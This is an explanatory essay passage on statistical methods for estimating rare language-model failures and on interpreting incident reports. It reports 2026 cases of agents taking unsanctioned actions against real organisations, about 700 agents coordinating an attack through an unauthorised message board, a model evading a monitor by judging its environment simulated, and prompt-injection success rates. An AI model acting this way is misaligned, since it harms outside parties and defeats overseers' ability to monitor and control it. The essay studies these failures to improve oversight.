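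Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied this to random prompts. They used three small models at temperature zero, so all the randomness came from the prompts. Each prompt was a string of independently chosen tokens, and there were eight kinds of prompt, such as hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. A "failure" meant that the model chose a particular token next. For each model and each kind of prompt, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion prompts to find the true probabilities, then selected 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 model runs, too few to expect even one occurrence.

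Importance sampling gave the best estimates. A second approach, which extrapolated from the model's internal activations, did less well but beat ordinary sampling. The reference probabilities were imprecise for the rarest tokens, since a one-in-a-billion token would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts.

Parulekar and Liu's *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) returned to Wu and Hilton's set-up and found that the best method depends on how heavily each kind of error is penalized. Wu and Hilton had scored an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which gives a penalty of about 6.7 if the estimate is ten times too low but only 1.4 if it is ten times too high. Parulekar and Liu found that a method that tends to overestimate can score best when underestimates are penalized much more heavily. When both errors are penalized about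 equally, their own method, which splits a rare event into a series of more common steps, did better on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. A regulator and a developer could therefore reasonably prefer different estimates for the same model.

Neither study used prompts like the ones people send. Jones and colleagues came closer, using realistic requests written by another language model, and asked how often the worst prompt in a much larger set would fail. They estimated each prompt's failure probability, p, then fitted a line through the ten highest on a scale where theory predicts that the extremes will follow a straight line. Such a line means that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically fails once in a million samples, and the worst in 1,000 fails once in 10,000. Then −log₁₀ p has fallen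 from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. Multiplying by two-thirds twice more gives about 1.8, so the worst prompt in 100,000 should fail about 1.7% of the time.

In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful response, which is quick to compute but misses responses that give the same information in other words. Each forecast uses a line fitted to ten points, so it is sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the test. The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, so it accounts for an increase in use but not for a change in that distribution. Jones and colleagues warn that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model.

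They also distinguish the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds some threshold from the chance of at least one failure when people send each prompt once. In their data, the chance of at least one harmful response across all the prompts could be high even when no single prompt was likely to produce one.

Angell and colleagues estimated the failure probability of a given prompt by shifting the model's internal activations in a direction that makes harmful answers more likely, sampling from this altered model and correcting for the shift. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that failure rate, 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of containing any failure.

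They then used estimates for some prompts to predict the worst risk among others, randomly assigning 30% of 7,725 rewordings to the estimates and 70% to represent later use. The predictions were accurate, but a real deployment would be a harder test. The second set was little more than twice the size of the first, and because the split was random, nearly every question probably had rewordings in both.

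Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, also kept the prompt fixed but adjusted the model's weights to make failures more common. They didn't need any examples of failures to start. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, chosen so that they could check the probabilities independently. After adjusting the weights of GPT-2 Small, the older and smaller of their two models, they needed only 128 samples to estimate the probability of an event rarer than one in ten million. On average across these events, 95% of repeated estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. With that margin, an estimate of one in a billion could support a claimed failure rate of one in a million for that prompt, but an estimate of one in two million would be too close to the claimed rate to support it.

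Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged. They pause generation at intervals, group the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end in failure, and take more samples from the riskier groups. Suppose 100 unfinished responses each have a weight of 0.01 and one looks risky. The method makes 50 copies of it, each with a weight of 0.0002, and draws 50 from the others, each with a weight of 0.0198. Each group keeps its total weight, so the final estimate is correct on average even if the guess about risk was wrong, though a poor guess makes the estimate less precise.

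These methods for fixed prompts work best when risk is spread evenly, because a few prompts then represent the rest. If one prompt in a million always fails, a developer who samples 1,000 prompts from her users' records has a 99.9% chance of missing it, even if she estimates the failure probability of each sampled prompt perfectly. Extrapolating from the worst prompts in her sample helps only if they show some sign of the risk, which they wouldn't if the model failed only on one secret phrase.

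Wu and Hilton studied internal activations with this difficulty in mind. They describe a model that outputs a hash, or scrambled code, of its input. It is practically impossible to find an input that produces a particular hash, but one can easily estimate that hash's probability by treating the output as random. Their extrapolation method also needs no failing prompt, but in their tests it was less accurate than importance sampling, which does need one.

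## 2025 and 2026: Updating on one reported AI failure when the number of uses is unknown

Most people who hear that a language model has failed can't resample the prompt or compute the probability of the failure. They see a published transcript or an incident report, which seldom includes the number of successful uses. A developer who claims at most one failure per million uses can answer that people have used the model billions of times, and a critic can reply that most failures went unreported. The report alone doesn't show which of them is right.

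### Why some report is almost certain

At a rate of exactly one failure per million uses, a billion uses produce about a thousand failures. Suppose people report a share r of all failures, so that each use leads to a reported failure with probability p × r. If uses are independent, putting pr in place of p in the earlier formula for at least one failure gives the chance of at least one report:

1 − e^(−npr).

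At a failure rate of one in a million, a billion uses produce about ten reports even if people report only one failure in a hundred. If they report only one in a thousand, the chance of at least one report is still 63%.

A report is therefore evidence about the product npr (the number of uses, the failure rate, and the fraction of failures reported), not about p alone. Over the same number of uses, a system that fails once per million uses and has every failure reported will produce as many reports, on average, as one that fails 100 times per million and has 1% of its failures reported. More reports won't distinguish the two systems unless r is measured separately, for example by checking a random sample of transcripts by hand to see how many failures the usual monitoring missed.

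### What one report shows about the rate

Suppose a critic says the true rate is 100 failures per million uses rather than one. The table gives the chance of at least one report at each rate, assuming people report every failure.

| Uses (n) | Chance at 1 per million | Chance at 100 per million | Likelihood ratio for the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 63% | 64 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | over 99.9% | 10.5 |
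| 1 million | 63% | almost 100% | 1.6 |
| 100 million | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1 |

A reader who doesn't know n has to average the chance of a report over the possible values of n. If 10,000 and 100 million uses are equally likely, that chance is about 50% at the lower failure rate and 82% at the higher one, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.6. The report is also evidence about n, so it would be wrong to average the ratios of 64 and 1 and get 32. If the rate is one per million, a report is about a hundred times more likely with 100 million uses than with 10,000, so a reader who trusts the developer should conclude that the system has probably had many uses.

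For the same reason, a small doubt about the number of uses can halve the ratio. If the reader is 99% sure there were 10,000 uses but allows a 1% chance of 100 million, the ratio falls from 64 to 32.

### One failure or at least one report

"At least one failure was reported" and "exactly one failure occurred" sound alike, but at large n they can support opposite conclusions. If exactly one failure occurred, the likelihood ratio for the higher rate is

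100 × e^(−99m),

where m is the number of failures expected at the lower rate. The ratio is 37 for 10,000 uses, passes 1 at about 46,500, and keeps falling. Over 100,000 uses, exactly one failure favours the lower rate by about 200 to 1, whereas learning only that there was at least one favours the higher rate by 10.5 to 1. Over a million uses, exactly one failure favours the lower rate by about 10^41 to 1.

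The AI's other uses count as successes only if someone would have noticed and reported a failure in them. A reader of one news story usually knows only that there was at least one failure, because journalists may pick a single striking case from many.

The inference is weaker still when a critic searches for failures. If he keeps trying until the system fails, he will eventually have a failure to publish whatever the failure rate, as long as it is above zero, so his report has a likelihood ratio of 1. The report becomes informative if he says how many attempts he made. A first failure on attempt 10,000 favours the higher rate by a factor of 37, if his attempts resemble ordinary use.

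Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives figures for attacks that hide instructions in material a model reads. Against OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time, and attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 3.1% chance, the second figure would be about 38%. The gap suggests that attacks almost never succeeded in some test situations and succeeded easily in others. Neither figure is a failure rate for ordinary users, who make no such attempts. If one use in 100,000 were a single attack of this kind, the attacks would add about 0.3 failures per million uses.

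### Ten runs out of 122

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published counts of both failures and uses. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise by agents, which are models that work through a task on their own over many steps. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the internet against real people or organisations. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

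Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 15% if the runs were independent. AISI reviewed all the runs after its security team noticed unusual traffic, so it probably found most of the failures. Its figures can also be broken down by model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 10% to 36% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 0.07% to 15% |
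| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% to 8% |

These intervals are too narrow because the runs were not independent. AISI catalogued 19 actions but said that most belonged to one sustained line of activity by a single agent. Later agents found and used accounts and other material that this agent had left online. If all ten runs stemmed from one original failure, the record would be closer to one failure in 122, with an interval from 0.02% to 4.5%. Even then, a rate of one per million would be hard to believe for this exercise, because at that rate the chance of any failure in 122 runs would be about 0.01%.

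Nobody had claimed such a rate for this exercise, and the conditions were unlike ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the permitted scope. AISI said it could not yet say how likely the behaviour was in other contexts. The 8.2% is therefore not a lower limit on the failure rate in ordinary use, where these conditions may never occur together.

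The 122 runs may also be unrepresentative, because AISI singled out this exercise after something went wrong in it. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations. If it found 10,000 earlier runs without a failure, the overall failure rate would fall to about 0.1%. But AISI says all its other evaluations already had finer controls on network access, so failure-free runs from those would be weak evidence about agents with open access.

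### One set of incidents, three denominators

Two weeks earlier, on 21 July, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, in six runs, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. According to the test instructions, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

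In September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, a single run in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. It had also widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million showed possible signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

| Records counted | Number | Runs with unauthorised access | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in the first review | 141,006 | 6 | 43 |
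| Transcripts with possible signs of internet access | 9.2 million | 7 | 0.76 |
| All transcripts searched | 481 million | 7 | 0.015 |

A claim of at most one such failure per million looks false in the top row and true in the other two. The rates differ by a factor of almost 3,000, although the failures are nearly the same. The largest total includes many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, so most of those transcripts had little chance of containing this kind of failure. Even the 9.2 million only contained traces such as web addresses. The most useful denominator would be the number of cybersecurity runs that actually had internet access, which Anthropic did not give.

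The seven runs also aren't independent failures, because four were runs of the same test and reached the same organisation, and all seven took place in environments built by one outside partner, Irregular. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet in a misconfigured Irregular test, but doesn't give the number of runs.

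Anthropic's review also shows how much r can change. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions, so without the review there might have been no report. Several disclosures came within weeks of each other in 2026 partly because OpenAI's announcement prompted a search. Exposure had also grown since Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations began in February 2025 with a set of 40 challenges. The number of reports can rise because of more testing and better searching, even if p stays the same or falls.

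Monitoring can also miss the failures that matter most. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, in which the model had published a harmful software package. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model had written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. A reporting share measured on other failures would have been far too high for this one.

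### Seven hundred agents in one attack

The total number of agents in the OpenAI incident is roughly known. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI had launched "tens of thousands of agents". About 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. If the total was between 20,000 and 90,000, between 0.8% and 3.5% of the agents joined the attack.

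With 700 failures, the usual formulas would give a very narrow interval, but they assume independent failures, and these agents had recruited one another through the message board. Counting test campaigns instead of agents gives one failure. The number of agents was also uncertain until outsiders looked closely. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts METR's figure with an earlier belief that one or two agents were involved.

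OpenAI said that it had run the tests without the safeguards it uses in its products, and that the model behind most of the activity was a research prototype it didn't intend to release. METR found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake. AISI and Anthropic also describe agents that went beyond their task after finding no permitted way to finish it.

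The failure rate in that situation may be very high. Anthropic built a simulation in which the only solution was outside the permitted scope, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Anthropic warned against taking the figure at face value, because an automated tester was trying to provoke such behaviour and the model correctly identified its surroundings as simulated. Even if the figure were accurate, the overall failure rate would also depend on how often the situation arises, which Anthropic says it doesn't know. For an overall rate of one per million, the situation could arise in no more than about 1.2 of every million uses.

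### A system card that gives its sample size

Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a result from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5. Hidden instructions did not hijack the model in any of 129 scenarios where it operated a web browser.

By the rule of three, zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios supports a failure rate of at most 2.3% for scenarios of that kind. One successful attack would have refuted the claim that Opus 5 had solved the problem, but it would only have raised the observed rate from 0% to 0.8% and the upper bound from 2.3% to 3.6%. The test provides little information about very low rates, because a model that failed in one scenario per thousand would pass all 129 about 88% of the time.

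The effect of another failure also depends on what the developer counts. VentureBeat reports that for the earlier Opus 4.8, Anthropic tested 129 browser environments with ten attempts in each, and published both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of environments with at least one success. If Anthropic used the same design for Opus 5, one success would have been 0.8% of the environments but only 0.08% of the attempts.

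A comparison between two models is harder to interpret if it counts only the failures a monitor caught. OpenAI reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have failed half as often, or the monitor may have caught half as large a share of its failures. The second explanation is worth considering because OpenAI also says in Astra's system card that the model's "monitorability" has decreased relative to Sol. The strength of the comparison also depends on the number of flags. If Astra received one flag and Sol received two, one more for Astra would erase the difference, but it would hardly matter if the counts were 100 and 200.

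### When a believable rate is not enough reason to continue

A developer could argue that a severe failure shouldn't change its plans if it expected the failure. Suppose it accepted a risk of one failure per million uses, and the first failure comes after about a million uses. This matches its prediction, so it has learned nothing that would justify stopping. If everyone stopped after any severe failure, they would eventually stop every system with a failure rate above zero, including those that replace something more dangerous.

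This argument about the rate is sound, but the decision also depends on how much harm a failure does. Suppose one failure does as much harm as 300,000 ordinary uses do good, and an engineer gives odds of 99 to 1 that the rate is one per million rather than 100 per million. Her expected rate is about two per million, so the expected harm is about 60% of the benefit and she goes ahead.

She then learns of a failure within 10,000 uses, all of which she could check. By Bayes' rule, her odds fall to about 1.6 to 1. She still thinks the claimed rate is more likely true than not, but her expected rate is now about 40 per million. The expected harm is about 12 times the benefit, so she should stop. If she had been equally unsure between 10,000 and 100 million uses, her odds would have fallen only to about 61 to 1, and the expected harm would have been 78% of the benefit. She could then continue,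 unless the failure also showed that each failure does twice the harm she had assumed.

A shared cause is another reason to stop. The developer assumes that the next use is independent of the failed one and carries the same small risk. But if every copy of a model has the same fault, or every test has the same misconfiguration, the next use under those conditions may fail too. Harm can also grow faster than the number of failures. METR found that the agents on the message board achieved things together that they could not have achieved alone, so 700 joint failures may be far worse than 700 separate ones.

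AISI ended all the runs within an hour of its alert. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found signs of internet access, before it had identified any of the incidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI took an affected system offline on 5 July and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Its agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

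OpenAI has since said that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The June decision may have been better than it looks in hindsight, because nobody has published how many similar alerts turned out not to matter. But stopping a test for a few days does little harm, and an intrusion into another organisation's systems can't be undone, so a short pause to look for a shared cause seems reasonable even when the claimed rate is still believable.

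### What an incident report should state

For a reported failure to count for or against a claimed rate, the report should state:

- what counts as a failure, and how many uses contained one
- how many uses could have contained one over the same period
- the model version, safeguards, instructions and kind of task
- who looked for failures, in which records, and what share of known failures the search finds
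- which failures had the same cause, and whether anyone has removed it

AISI's report comes closest, although it includes no estimate of how many failures its review might have missed. Anthropic's wider search found all four known incidents again, but that is a weak check, because a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

Anthropic also says it will regularly publish what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. If outsiders can confirm that a company follows such criteria, they can treat a period without reports as some evidence of few failures.

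Companies may regard the exact number of uses as a trade secret, and OpenAI had METR remove some quantities from its report for intellectual property reasons. A narrow range can be enough. If a company reports exactly one failure in 10,000 to 20,000 uses, the likelihood ratio for 100 failures per million over one per million is between 14 and 37. If the range is 10,000 to 100,000, the same failure could favour the higher rate by 37 to 1 or the lower rate by 200 to 1.
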